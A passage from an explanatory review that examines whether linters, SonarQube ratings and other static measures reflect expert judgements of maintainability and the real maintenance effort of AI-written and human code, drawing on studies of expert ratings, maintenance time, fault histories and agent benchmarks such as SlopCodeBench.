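Afrin and colleagues tested far more code, giving three models 230 Python tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, ten times each. Flake8 reported more findings for every other language than for English, with all three models. Pylint did too, except for GPT-4o mini with Chinese prompts. SonarCloud mostly reported fewer code smells for Chinese, Spanish and Italian prompts, and more only for Hindi. Prompting in a language other than English therefore appears to make code worse by pylint's and flake8's measures, but usually slightly better by SonarCloud's.

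Much of the conflict comes from the types of finding each tool reports. Most of the additional pylint and flake8 findings are about formatting, which SonarCloud largely ignores. More severe findings, such as pylint's errors, do not increase consistently. Hindi is the only language for which all three tools show a change in the same direction, which makes it the most credible case of a real difference. The same explanation fits OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, whose code had several times o3's density of pylint findings but a lower density of SonarQube findings.

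Afrin and colleagues chose their tools partly for being independent of configuration, so they left out Checkstyle, whose results depend on each team's settings. But their flake8 findings include missing docstrings and risky practices such as using a list as a default argument, which flake8 reports only with plugins installed. Their flake8 totals are therefore not comparable with those in the quantization study.

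In one of their examples, the English prompt produced a function whose first line ends in `# pylint:disable=redefined-builtin`, which suppresses the warning about an argument sharing its name with Python's built-in `object`. The code from the Chinese prompt uses the same argument name without the comment, so by default pylint would warn about the Chinese version only, although the two functions do the same thing.

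Afrin and colleagues left SonarCloud out of their second benchmark, ClassEval, in which models write whole classes, because pylint and SonarCloud had given "consistent warning-count orderings" on the first. That claim is hard to reconcile with the opposite movements for Spanish and Italian. On ClassEval, the differences between languages in pylint and flake8 findings were negligible for all three models.

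## Do the ratings match expert judgements of maintainability?

When pylint, flake8 and SonarQube disagree about the same code, deciding which is right requires a standard from outside the tools. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of metrics for research software, distinguishes constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is an abstract property of interest, such as maintainability. An indicator is something observable that people believe is related to the construct, and a metric is a repeatable calculation that gives the indicator a value. SonarQube's debt ratio is a metric whose arithmetic anyone can check, but whether it indicates maintainability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after.

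Much of the research on AI-written code assumes that its measures of maintainability are valid. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that the studies typically infer maintainability from code smells, technical debt and breaches of coding standards, and seldom from how much effort the code takes to maintain. One way to test that inference is to compare the tools' output with experienced programmers' judgements of how maintainable the same code is.

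### Seventy professionals and 519 Java classes

The best data of this kind come from *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020). For this study, 70 professionals from three universities and companies such as Airbus, BMW and Facebook rated code from five open-source and four commercial Java projects.

Each rater saw one class at a time, which in Java usually means one file. They rated five statements on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with no neutral option. The statements were that the code was easy to read, that its meaning was clear, that it was complex, that it should be split up, and that it was maintainable overall. Schnappinger and colleagues showed the raters no metrics, to keep them from judging a class by its numbers without reading it.

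The raters submitted 1,976 ratings, and 519 classes received at least the three valid ratings needed for inclusion. An algorithm then estimated each rater's reliability and the most probable label for each class. By these consensus labels, 78% of the classes were maintainable.

The raters often disagreed. In 73% of the 2,872 pairs of ratings for the same class, the two people differed on at least one statement. In 17% of pairs they differed by more than one point per statement on average, which Schnappinger and colleagues call significant. This is a share of pairs, though later papers sometimes describe it as a share of files. Two experts gave one class nearly opposite ratings. It had both simple and complex methods, and obscure variable names but good documentation, so there was evidence for both views. Among raters from one company, significant disagreement fell to 9.9% of pairs, which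 fits the ISO standard's idea that maintainability depends on the intended maintainers.

Of the four specific statements, the one about clear meaning correlated most strongly with the overall rating, at 0.80. The other three correlated at between 0.72 and 0.74. This is a problem for linters, which check the form of code and can detect little of what it means. However, some raters also wrote complaints about broken coding conventions, commented-out code and missing explanations, which linter rules typically cover.

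### How the tools compared with the experts

In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg and colleagues used these labels to test SonarQube and two rival measures. They used the 304 classes from the open-source projects because the commercial code is not public. The experts had judged 238 of these maintainable and 66 hard to maintain.

One rival was Code Health, from the Swedish company CodeScene. It checks Java code for 25 code smells, such as very large classes, deep nesting and duplicated code, and combines them into a score from 1 to 10 for each file. CodeScene considers a file healthy if it scores 9 or higher.

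The other was Microsoft's version of the Maintainability Index, which Oman and Hagemeister proposed in 1992 and calibrated on Hewlett-Packard's projects:

```
index = max(0, (171 - 5.2 * ln(V) - 0.23 * C - 16.2 * ln(L)) * 100 / 171)
```

Here `L` is the number of lines, `C` is the cyclomatic complexity, `ln` is the natural logarithm, and `V` is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and operands. The best value is 100, and Microsoft treats anything below 20 as a problem. Length has the largest effect on the score. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points even if nothing else changes, about as much as adding 49 branches. Molnar and Motogna (2020), in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Open-Source Software Maintainability*, list other criticisms: tools implement different versions of the formula and disagree about the threshold for poor code, and the formula ignores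 the relations between classes.

Borg and colleagues also included a line count and a machine-learning model that other researchers had trained on the expert labels. They compared the measures mainly by AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random hard-to-maintain file as worse than a random easy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns below show results at a particular cut-off.

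| Measure | AUC | Flags a file if | Flagged files that experts found hard | Hard files that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.97 | Model predicts "hard" | 83% | 81% |
| Code Health | 0.95 | Score is below 9 | 89% | 77% |
| Line count | 0.95 | Over 275 lines | 87% | 71% |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 | Index is below 20 | 64% | 55% |
| SonarQube's debt in minutes | 0.86 | Debt is at least 189 minutes | 75% | 50% |
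| Average expert | 0.83 | | | |
| SonarQube's debt ratio | 0.60 | Ratio is over 5% | 11% | 12% |

The debt ratio, which determines SonarQube's letter rating, came last by a wide margin. A file loses its A at a cut-off of 5%, and there the ratio did worse than chance. Files that experts found easy to maintain were about twice as likely to lose their A as files they found hard (26% against 12%). The percentages imply that about 70 files got a B or lower and that the experts had found only 8 of them hard to maintain, whereas 70 files picked at random would have included about 15.

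The debt in minutes did much better, although SonarQube does not use it for the rating. The 189-minute cut-off is the one that worked best on these same files, so the percentages in its row are optimistic, but the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

The baseline in the expert row comes from how far individual experts deviate from the consensus, according to the Technical University of Munich, where Schnappinger and Pretschner worked. The consensus includes each expert's own vote, so the baseline somewhat favours the experts. A tool that beats it is closer to the panel's joint opinion than a typical member was, but isn't necessarily a better judge of code. Borg and colleagues also compare the measures on F1, which combines precision and recall. The average expert had an F1 of 0.88 for finding the maintainable files, but so would a rule that called every file maintainable, because 78% of them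 were.

### A five-line class with a D

The clearest false alarm was a five-line class from JSweet, a program that translates Java into JavaScript. SonarQube reported three findings: a field should be either a constant or non-public, the same field should be `final`, and the constructor should not be empty. The estimated repair times add up to 35 minutes. The estimated writing time is 150 minutes, at 30 minutes a line, so the debt ratio is 23.3%, which is a D. The experts found the class maintainable, and every other measure in the table classed it the same way.

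SonarQube counts part of the debt twice, since turning the field into a constant would also make it `final` and so remove two findings with one edit. But the main cause of the low rating is that it divides the debt by the length of the class. With the same 35 minutes of debt, the class would have an A if it were at least 24 lines long.

The file with the worst debt ratio was another small class from JSweet, with 31 findings and a ratio of 33.5%. The experts also judged it maintainable, although most of its lines broke a rule about naming, keyword order or field visibility.

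Experts tend to rate long files as harder to maintain, and long files also tend to have more debt, so the debt in minutes agrees with the experts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86. Dividing it by the number of lines removes the effect of length, and the AUC drops to 0.60. The resulting ratio mostly reflects the density of minor findings, which is highest in tiny files. The SQALE method divides by size so that a large file doesn't look bad merely for being large, but on these files the correction was much too strong. Borg and colleagues warn that the same problem affects studies that measure debt per line directly.

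SonarQube's users mostly look at the rating of a whole project, which a five-line class barely affects, and the benchmark did not test project ratings. But evaluators of AI-written code rate much shorter pieces of code. The answers in Huang and colleagues' study of LiveCodeBench averaged between about 10 and 47 source lines, the range where the letter rating is least reliable.

Line count would not help with such answers either, because nearly all of them are far below 275 lines and would pass.

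### Objections to the benchmark

Tornhill, Borg and Ezzouhri, who wrote the comparison, had a commercial interest in it. Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri had been an intern there. The paper discloses all this. CodeScene's marketing makes a stronger claim than the paper, advertising the result as showing that Code Health is "6 times more accurate" than SonarQube. By the usual measure of accuracy, the share of files classified correctly, Code Health got 93% and SonarQube's debt ratio got 61%.

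This is a good reason to be careful about the 0.95 for Code Health, but it matters less for SonarQube's 0.60. Other people had produced the labels, Borg and colleagues published their data and code, and the arithmetic for the five-line class is easy to check by hand. The results are not especially flattering to CodeScene either, because a count of lines ranked the files as well as Code Health did. Borg and colleagues argue that Code Health is still more useful because it tells developers what to fix.

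A separate team had already found that size predicts maintainability well on the same 304 files. In *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction*, Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues (2023) reported an AUC of 0.95 for models trained on size alone and 0.97 for models trained on all their metrics. They did not test SonarQube's rating, though, and no one outside CodeScene seems to have repeated that part of the comparison. Sonar appears not to have replied publicly.

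The sample is a more serious weakness, and Borg and colleagues call it the major threat to their conclusions. All the code is Java, from releases between 2010 and 2019. According to Bertrand and colleagues' breakdown, 43 of the 66 hard files come from one project, the 3D modelling program Art of Illusion. Labelling every Art of Illusion file hard and every other file easy would give an AUC of about 0.76 without any analysis of the code.

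Measures that do well on this sample may do less well elsewhere. When Bertrand and colleagues tested the 275-line rule on one project at a time, its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67, with large differences between projects. The AUC of their best models fell from 0.97 to 0.90. (The rule's 0.84 is lower than the 0.95 in the table because a single cut-off can only sort files into two groups.) Schnappinger and colleagues also deliberately included more unusual files than a random sample would contain, which probably made it easier to tell hard files from easy ones.

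The experts may also have been partly rating length. In the questionnaire, the question about overall maintainability came right after one about whether the class should be split up, which may have made them think about size. They also saw each class in isolation. Splitting a 600-line class into six makes each piece look simpler, but a maintainer then has to follow calls between six files, and the raters could not see that extra work.

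Larger code probably is harder to maintain, at least up to a point, but size does not explain everything in the ratings. *Human level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics*, a later study by Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, again found that simple measures such as the size of a class and its methods predicted the labels best. Bertrand and colleagues found the same for the coarse division into easy and hard. But when they predicted the average of the experts' ratings on the full scale, models with all the metrics had a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for models with size alone. This may be because, in their plot of the data, very long classes almost never got good ratings, while short classes got both good and bad ones. Line counts are therefore least useful for telling good short code from bad short code, which is what evaluators of AI-written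 answers need to do.

Finally, the consensus labels are opinions. Schnappinger and colleagues define maintainability as the estimated future effort of maintaining a class, and nobody measured that effort. Estimates by three professionals are better evidence than a formula with a default of 30 minutes a line, but they are still a proxy. For some projects, Schnappinger and colleagues chose an old release so that others could later compare the ratings with the actual maintenance effort.

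None of these objections makes the debt ratio a good measure of maintainability. If the experts overrated the importance of length, 0.95 overstates the value of a line count, but SonarQube still gave a D to a five-line class with little wrong with it.

### Code Health since the benchmark

CodeScene's researchers have since relied on the benchmark. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), which proposes a way for organisations to set maintainability targets, uses Code Health because it "outperformed the alternatives", though the paper also notes that counting lines often works surprisingly well. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that Code Health agrees with human judgement better than competing metrics do. This is true at the cut-offs in the table, where Code Health raised slightly fewer false alarms than the line count and caught a few more of the hard files, but the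 two tied on AUC.

The newer studies mostly test instead whether Code Health predicts how well AI models cope with existing code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, AI coding tools were more likely to introduce defects into code with low Code Health. In another, models writing tests needed more input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for less healthy files. After adjusting for the number of lines, this difference remained in Java and C++ but largely disappeared in a smaller Python sample. Ramirez and Ekler, who are not connected with CodeScene, compared the Maintainability Index with AI agents' success at fixing reported problems in real projects, and found that the correlation varied between models.

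*Echoes of AI* (2025) studies how AI assistants affect code that people later maintain, and measures both Code Health and the time programmers needed to adapt the code. The researchers made the Code Health scoring more sensitive than the standard version, so the scores are not comparable with those in the benchmark.

These studies may show that Code Health is useful, but they add no new human ratings of maintainability. The evidence that it agrees with human judges still comes only from 304 Java files.

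### Cognitive complexity and comprehension

Cognitive complexity, one of the measures SonarQube uses, has better support than SonarQube's rating. SonarSource introduced it with evidence from 22 open-source projects, where it had an acceptance rate of 77%, judged by whether teams fixed the code that the tool flagged. This shows that developers were willing to follow the tool, but they might have done so for any plausible warning.

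Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, tested whether the measure reflects how hard code is to understand. They obtained data from ten earlier experiments in which people tried to understand code, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations, and calculated the cognitive complexity of each snippet. Higher cognitive complexity went with longer comprehension times and worse ratings of understandability. The results were mixed for whether people answered questions about the code correctly and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

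This is a better record than most metrics have. Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite a study by Scalabrino and others that tested 121 metrics and concluded that none captured understandability, although a reanalysis of its data found small effects for some code features. The more recent *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) is less encouraging. It found that cyclomatic and cognitive complexity were both only modest predictors of how understandable early-career developers found code.

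Cognitive complexity affects SonarQube's letter rating only when a function exceeds the limit, and most short AI-written functions are far below it. Even if cognitive complexity were an excellent measure, it would therefore do little to improve the rating.

### Pylint and flake8

No published study seems to have compared pylint's score with expert ratings of maintainability, or even of readability. Researchers use the score as a measure of quality anyway. For example, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), which examines whether a model writes different code for users with different personas, describes the average pylint score of 4.14 without a persona as moderate, although nobody has established what programmers think of code with that score.

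The Java benchmark gives some reason to doubt that they do. Borg and colleagues conclude that many of SonarQube's minor rules, such as naming and coding conventions, don't reflect what people see as maintainability problems and belong in linters instead. Such rules account for much of pylint's output on AI-written code. Pylint also divides its count of findings by code length, so a long file can outscore a short one with far fewer findings, although experts like those in the Java study would probably find the long file harder to maintain. This prediction is based on a different tool and language, however, and Malviya-Thakur and colleagues note that quality metrics transfer well within a language and domain but poorly across them.

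*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) comes closest to a direct comparison. It studied code written with Copilot and code written by people working in pairs, and counted breaches of Python's style guide per line, much like counting flake8 warnings per line. Separately, five programmers rated the readability of 20 snippets without knowing whether a person or Copilot had written them. The study used both measures to compare Copilot's code with human code, and a sample of 20 would be too small to show how well the style counts predict the ratings.

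A few researchers have tested individual style rules. Roberto and da Costa (2024), in *Assessing Python Style Guides*, had 32 students, all Python novices, work out the output of short programs while a camera tracked their eyes. Each program had one version that followed one of four recommendations in the style guide and another that broke it. Each student saw only one version of each program.

| Recommendation | Median time to solve, rule broken | Median time, rule followed | Does flake8 check it by default? |
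|---|---|---|---|
| Break a long sum before the operator, not after | 30.7 s | 19.8 s | No |
| One statement per line | 42.9 s | 32.5 s | Yes |
| Write `if greeting:` instead of `if greeting == True:` | 13.6 s | 15.9 s | Yes |
| Write `x*x + y*y` instead of `x * x + y * y` | 20.0 s | 18.9 s | No |

Only the rule about line breaks had a clear benefit, and it is one of the disputed rules that flake8 leaves off by default. Putting each statement on its own line may have helped, but the difference could be chance. Students were slower with the recommended way of testing a true-or-false value, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. About 81% of the students preferred the spacing that the style guide advises against, and their times for the two versions were nearly the same. Experienced programmers might react differently, and predicting the output of an 11-line program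 is a small part of maintenance. Still, these results give little support to the idea that each flake8 finding marks code that readers find hard to understand.

*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) compared developers' ratings of AI-generated Java with scores from several automatic readability models. Agreement was fairly low overall, but moderate for the best-known recent model, by Scalabrino and colleagues.

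*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem in different ways, for example with few or many comments, or with one function or several. For each pair, three of 73 experts said which version they preferred and how strongly. The data are public, so someone could run pylint on both versions and count how often the experts preferred the one with the higher score.

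Pylint would not distinguish the two versions in many of the 765 pairs that differ in commenting, since ordinary comments do not affect its score. The experts also stated which version they preferred, which may not be the one they would judge easier to change. In a survey by the same team, 25 programmers said that how much they valued comments, modularity and the other qualities depended on the company and the project, and a single score for all projects cannot reflect those differences.

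## Do the findings predict the cost of changing code?

Expert ratings only estimate how much effort code will take to maintain. A static measure has predictive validity if code with more findings later takes longer to change or breaks more often. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues report that quality metrics vary in their predictive validity. Some researchers test it by timing programmers as they work. Others count changes and bug fixes in the histories of many projects, which covers far more code but doesn't show how long the work took.

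### Six developers and four Java systems

*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, has the most detailed record of maintenance time. Four companies had each built a web system to the same specification, and after two years of use all four systems needed changes. The researchers hired six developers, who each did three tasks on one system and then repeated them on a second. Two tasks adapted the system to a new platform, and the third added customised reports. The work took each developer three to four weeks. An editor plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file. Together they modified 298 files.

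The researchers had already counted 12 kinds of code smell in the files, including God Class (a class that does too much) and Feature Envy (a method that relies mostly on another class's data). They then tested whether files with more smells took longer to change, adjusting for the developer, the system, the round, the file's length and the number of changes made to it.

After these adjustments, none of the 12 smells was associated with longer maintenance time, and one, a class that ignores much of what it inherits, was associated with shorter time. File length and the number of changes accounted for almost all the variation that the statistical model explained. Sjøberg and colleagues concluded that reducing the amount of code might help more than removing smells.

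Adjusting for the number of changes may have hidden some of the extra time the smells caused. The researchers treated that number as a sign of how well a developer had worked, since a poor first attempt leads to more edits. But a smell could also cause extra edits. If a tangled class makes a developer edit it six times instead of twice, the adjustment attributes the extra time to the number of edits rather than to the tangled code.

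*Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a paper by researchers at CodeScene, reports that Soh and others reanalysed the same data by dividing the recorded time into reading, editing, searching and navigating. Smells mattered more than file size for editing and navigating. An effect on some activities can therefore disappear in the total time.

Most of the 12 smells concern how work is divided among classes, which pylint and flake8 barely examine, so the study is only indirect evidence about linters. Still, if the effect of large design faults on maintenance time is hard to detect, the effect of a missing docstring is unlikely to be easier to detect.

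### File size as a confounder

File size is a confounder that affects nearly every study of this question, because a larger file usually has more findings and takes more effort to maintain. Suppose a linter reports one finding for every 50 lines and a maintainer reads 10 lines a minute. A 100-line file has 2 findings and takes 10 minutes to read, and a 1,000-line file has 20 findings and takes 100 minutes. The number of findings predicts the reading time perfectly, although removing every finding would save no time.

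The four Java systems had a similar but weaker pattern. Files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none, and the correlation between file size and smells averaged 0.53.

*Increasing, not Diminishing* cites CodeScene's earlier finding that developers took on average 124% longer to resolve issues in low-quality code than in high-quality code. File size may also explain part of this gap, because CodeScene's Code Health score is lower for very large classes.

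Researchers can adjust for size in a regression, as Sjøberg and colleagues did, or divide each measure by the number of lines. Division can overcorrect and make a long class that people edit constantly look stable, because ten changes amount to one change per line in a 10-line class but 0.01 per line in a 1,000-line class.

Regression has a different weakness because it treats code length as given, although programmers partly choose it. The four companies built the same functionality in 4,983, 8,205, 9,960 and 26,679 lines of Java. If one of them copied code instead of reusing it, its files became longer, and a regression would attribute some of the extra effort caused by copying to file size.

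In the study with the best time records, code length was one of the two factors associated with effort. However, pylint's score and SonarQube's maintainability rating both divide by length, which makes longer programs look better.

### Changes and faults in 33 Apache projects

Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019) ran the largest test of SonarQube's findings in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*. They took snapshots of 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation every six months, which gave 200,893 classes, and ran SonarQube's default rules on each snapshot. About half the classes had at least one finding. For each class, they counted the changes between one snapshot and the next and the bug fixes that altered the class, then divided both counts by the number of lines.

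Classes with findings changed slightly more often than classes without any, and had almost exactly as many faults. With so many classes, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the effect size is more informative. The study reports it as Cliff's delta, which converts directly to an AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that a random class with findings has more changes or faults per line than a random class without any.

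| Classes with | More changes per line | More faults per line |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 17 or more findings | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| A maintainability finding (code smell) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A reliability finding (bug) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| An informational finding | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| A blocker, the most severe level | 0.55 | 0.53 |

SonarQube's labels predicted little better than its totals. Classes with findings of the type "bug", which is meant to mark code that will fail, had no more faults than clean classes. Informational findings, which SonarQube classifies as neither bugs nor quality flaws, were more strongly linked to later changes than blockers were.

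Three features of the study could make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Most classes did not change within a given six months, and these ties pull the figures towards 0.5. Faults were even rarer than changes. The Apache projects also review code strictly, so programmers may have fixed the most harmful problems before any snapshot recorded them.

The study also measured changes rather than the effort they took. Programmers may edit a class often because it is badly written or because it is central to the product, and a count of changes does not show which.

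Other studies have found stronger links. Lenarduzzi and colleagues cite Tollin and others, who found that classes with more SonarQube findings changed more often in two industrial projects, written in C# and JavaScript. They also cite a study of ten PHP projects, where more technical debt was associated with more extra work during bug fixing. The direction of the link is fairly consistent, but its strength varies with the projects and the language.

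### The case for single rules

Some findings can be useful even when the average finding predicts little. Suppose a tool has 150 rules that are broken equally often, and that breaking any of 10 of them doubles the risk of a fault while breaking the other 140 has no effect. The average finding would then raise the risk by only 7%, which a study of total findings could easily miss. In practice, the rules that don't affect risk are often the ones broken most, which lowers the average further.

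A finding can also be worth fixing even if it doesn't predict maintenance effort. The shared default list in `add_item` is a bug, and a database query that lets an attacker insert commands is a risk from the day it goes live. Falessi and others, whom Lenarduzzi and colleagues cite, used machine learning to estimate that 20% of the faults in one industrial project could have been avoided without its SonarQube findings, but nobody removed the findings to check this.

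The best evidence on single rules is in *Follow Your Nose* (Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson, 2021), which examined 151 Checkstyle rules in 31,687 Java files from 677 GitHub projects. The paper listed the properties a code smell should have if it caused lower quality, and checked each rule against measures of quality, productivity and how efficiently developers found bugs. Fewer than 20% of the rules were potentially causal, and only a handful were fairly robust.

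The rules most strongly linked to quality concerned simplicity, defensive programming (guarding against unexpected inputs and errors) and abstraction. Files that broke none of the potentially causal rules were 50% more likely to be of high quality. Developers left most smells in place, and the ones they removed tended to be easy to fix rather than important. A team trying to reduce its total number of findings also has a reason to fix the easy ones instead of the important ones.

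The Apache study gives less support to particular rules. Its data confirmed SonarQube's severity rating for only nine of the 80 code smell rules marked as major. Two code smell rules had a noticeable link to faults, and one of them concerns where a closing brace goes. Brace placement seems unlikely to cause faults. With 173 rules tested, a few will stand out by chance, and the rule may also mark projects or authors who are careless in other ways.

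All of this evidence is about Java, so it applies to Python linters only by analogy. Pylint has rules of the kinds that did well, such as a simplicity rule against functions with too many branches and a defensive programming rule against catching every possible exception. A developer has more reason to act on these than on stray spaces or missing file descriptions, since layout and documentation are not among the kinds that Amit and colleagues found strongest. Yet pylint's score gives all four rules a weight of 1.

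### How accurate SonarQube's repair times are

SonarQube's debt ratio depends on its estimates of how long each finding takes to fix. *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time* (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2020) compared these estimates with the time real repairs took. In a software quality course at the University of Bari, 81 final-year students worked in teams to fix findings in 21 open-source Java projects. Each project had more than 10,000 lines and tests that would show whether a repair had broken something. In most cases, SonarQube's estimate was higher than the time the students took.

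The students were new to the projects and had little professional experience. Developers who knew the code would probably have been faster, which would make the overestimate larger. SonarQube's documentation does not specify what kind of developer the estimates are based on.

SonarQube overestimated some repairs more than others, so its errors could change the order of projects as well as make their letter ratings too harsh. In an earlier round with 65 of the students, its estimates were closest for code smells and furthest off for bugs. That is somewhat reassuring for the maintainability rating, which in Standard Experience counts only code smells.

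Baldassarre and colleagues chose projects in which at least two of SonarQube's three ratings were below A, but all 21 projects had an A for maintainability. Apache PDFBox has 135,000 lines and 51 days of code smell debt, a debt ratio of about 0.6%. GameComposer has 22,000 lines and 59 days of debt, a ratio of about 4.3%. Both are rated A, although GameComposer has seven times as much debt per line.

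Sonar has used repair-time figures to argue that technical debt is costly. Gupta's company blog post, *New research from Sonar on cost of technical debt*, draws on more than 200 projects and puts the cost for a million-line project at $306,000 a year, or 5,500 developer hours. If those hours come from SonarQube's own estimates, they are probably too high as well.

As for the extra work that comes from leaving findings unfixed, Baldassarre and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the technical debt SonarQube measured had little effect on how long teams took to add features and fix bugs.

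### People extending code written with AI help

Borg, who led the comparison of SonarQube with the expert ratings, also led *Echoes of AI*, a preregistered experiment that timed people as they changed AI-assisted code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 39 working solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. Across both phases, 95% of the participants were professionals.

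The 40 people who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who extended code written without AI took 173. The 37-minute difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI group. Test coverage was about 70% in both groups, and average Code Health was nearly the same, at 8.49 for the AI group and 8.44 for the other.

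The experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, which made the recorded times unreliable. The researchers mostly replaced those times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour.

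Some static findings did differ between the groups. An already complex method became more complex in 55% of the solutions built on AI-assisted code, against 31% of the others. Long compound conditions appeared in 18% against 3%. Methods that pass around many basic values, such as numbers and text, were more common in the group without AI, appearing in 26% of solutions against 8%. These differences arose while the second developer worked, so any extra work they cause would fall on a third developer, whom the experiment did not include. The study directly measured the time taken for the first change to AI-assisted code, but it has only static measures for later changes.

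The study averages Code Health over all files and weights them by length, so a lot of clean new code hides the problems in the old code. One participant, for example, used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines and got the second-highest Code Health of the first phase. Roughly 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a styling library. The highest score went to another heavy AI user, who added 3,094 lines. The researchers acknowledge that a larger codebase takes more effort to maintain.

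The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The results therefore apply to code that a person wrote with an assistant, but less clearly to code from current agents.

### The first six months of agent-written files

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked what happened to agent-written files after projects accepted them. The study sampled 508 files written by Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor from 100 popular GitHub repositories, and 508 human-written files from the same repositories and period. It then collected every later change to these files up to the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

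| | Agent-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Commits that add features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Commits that fix bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Commits by people | 83% | 93% |

In the first month, agent-written files received about half as many commits as human-written ones, and those commits changed a smaller share of each file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, agent-written files averaged 0.36 bug-fixing commits, compared with 0.56 for human-written files.

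The smaller number of repairs to agents' code might suggest that it is not much harder to maintain, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may hardly be in use. The study observed commits but not the time spent on them, so a commit that took five minutes counts as much as one that took a day. An automatic classifier with a precision of about 78% sorted the commits into types, and the researchers matched files by repository and period but not by purpose.

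Sawada and colleagues did not run a static analyser on the files, so they could not test whether files with more findings needed more repairs. They cite a study by Paul and others that found 63% more code smells in AI-generated code than in human-written code. If the agent-written files they studied also had more smells, those smells did not lead to more bug fixes within six months.

He et al. come closer to connecting findings with a slowdown. They compared 806 GitHub projects before and after the projects adopted Cursor. Sawada et al. report that, in this study, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Development sped up at first, but the gain did not last. This is consistent with findings predicting slower development, but the study measured speed by commits and added lines. A project that adds code quickly will collect more warnings whatever its quality, so size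 may again explain part of the link.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, planned study in which agents will redo bug fixes and other changes made before 2021. The study will draw on 628,000 candidate issues and use SonarQube, CodeScene and a third analyser to compare the agents' code with the human developers' code. It will show whether agents accumulate more debt as the tools define it, but not whether that debt slows developers down, because nobody will maintain the agents' versions.

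### Agents extending their own code

Most benchmarks don't test how an agent's early design decisions affect its later work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and has to extend its own earlier program. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more programming languages, so an agent that designed its search only for Python has to rework it. The agents never see the tests, and they start each checkpoint with the existing code but no memory of writing it.

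Orlanski and colleagues track two static measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity * sqrt(lines in the function)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

A 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3, each has a mass of 12, and erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less brings erosion to 0, although nearly all the branches remain.

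Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints by adding near-identical branches for each new option.

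The benchmark also measures spending and correctness directly. Agents spent 2.2 times as much per checkpoint at the end of a problem as at the start, and the share of checkpoints that met the core requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints.

Cost would probably have risen over the later changes even in a tidy program, because the programs were longer by then and the specifications had accumulated. The rise therefore doesn't show that eroded code made those changes harder. A comparison between models doesn't settle the question either, since GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both passed 10.7% of the checkpoints, although their average erosion was 0.51 and 0.76.

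A better test comes from prompts that told the agents to avoid bloated code, because the problems stay the same and only the instructions change:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Against bloat | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
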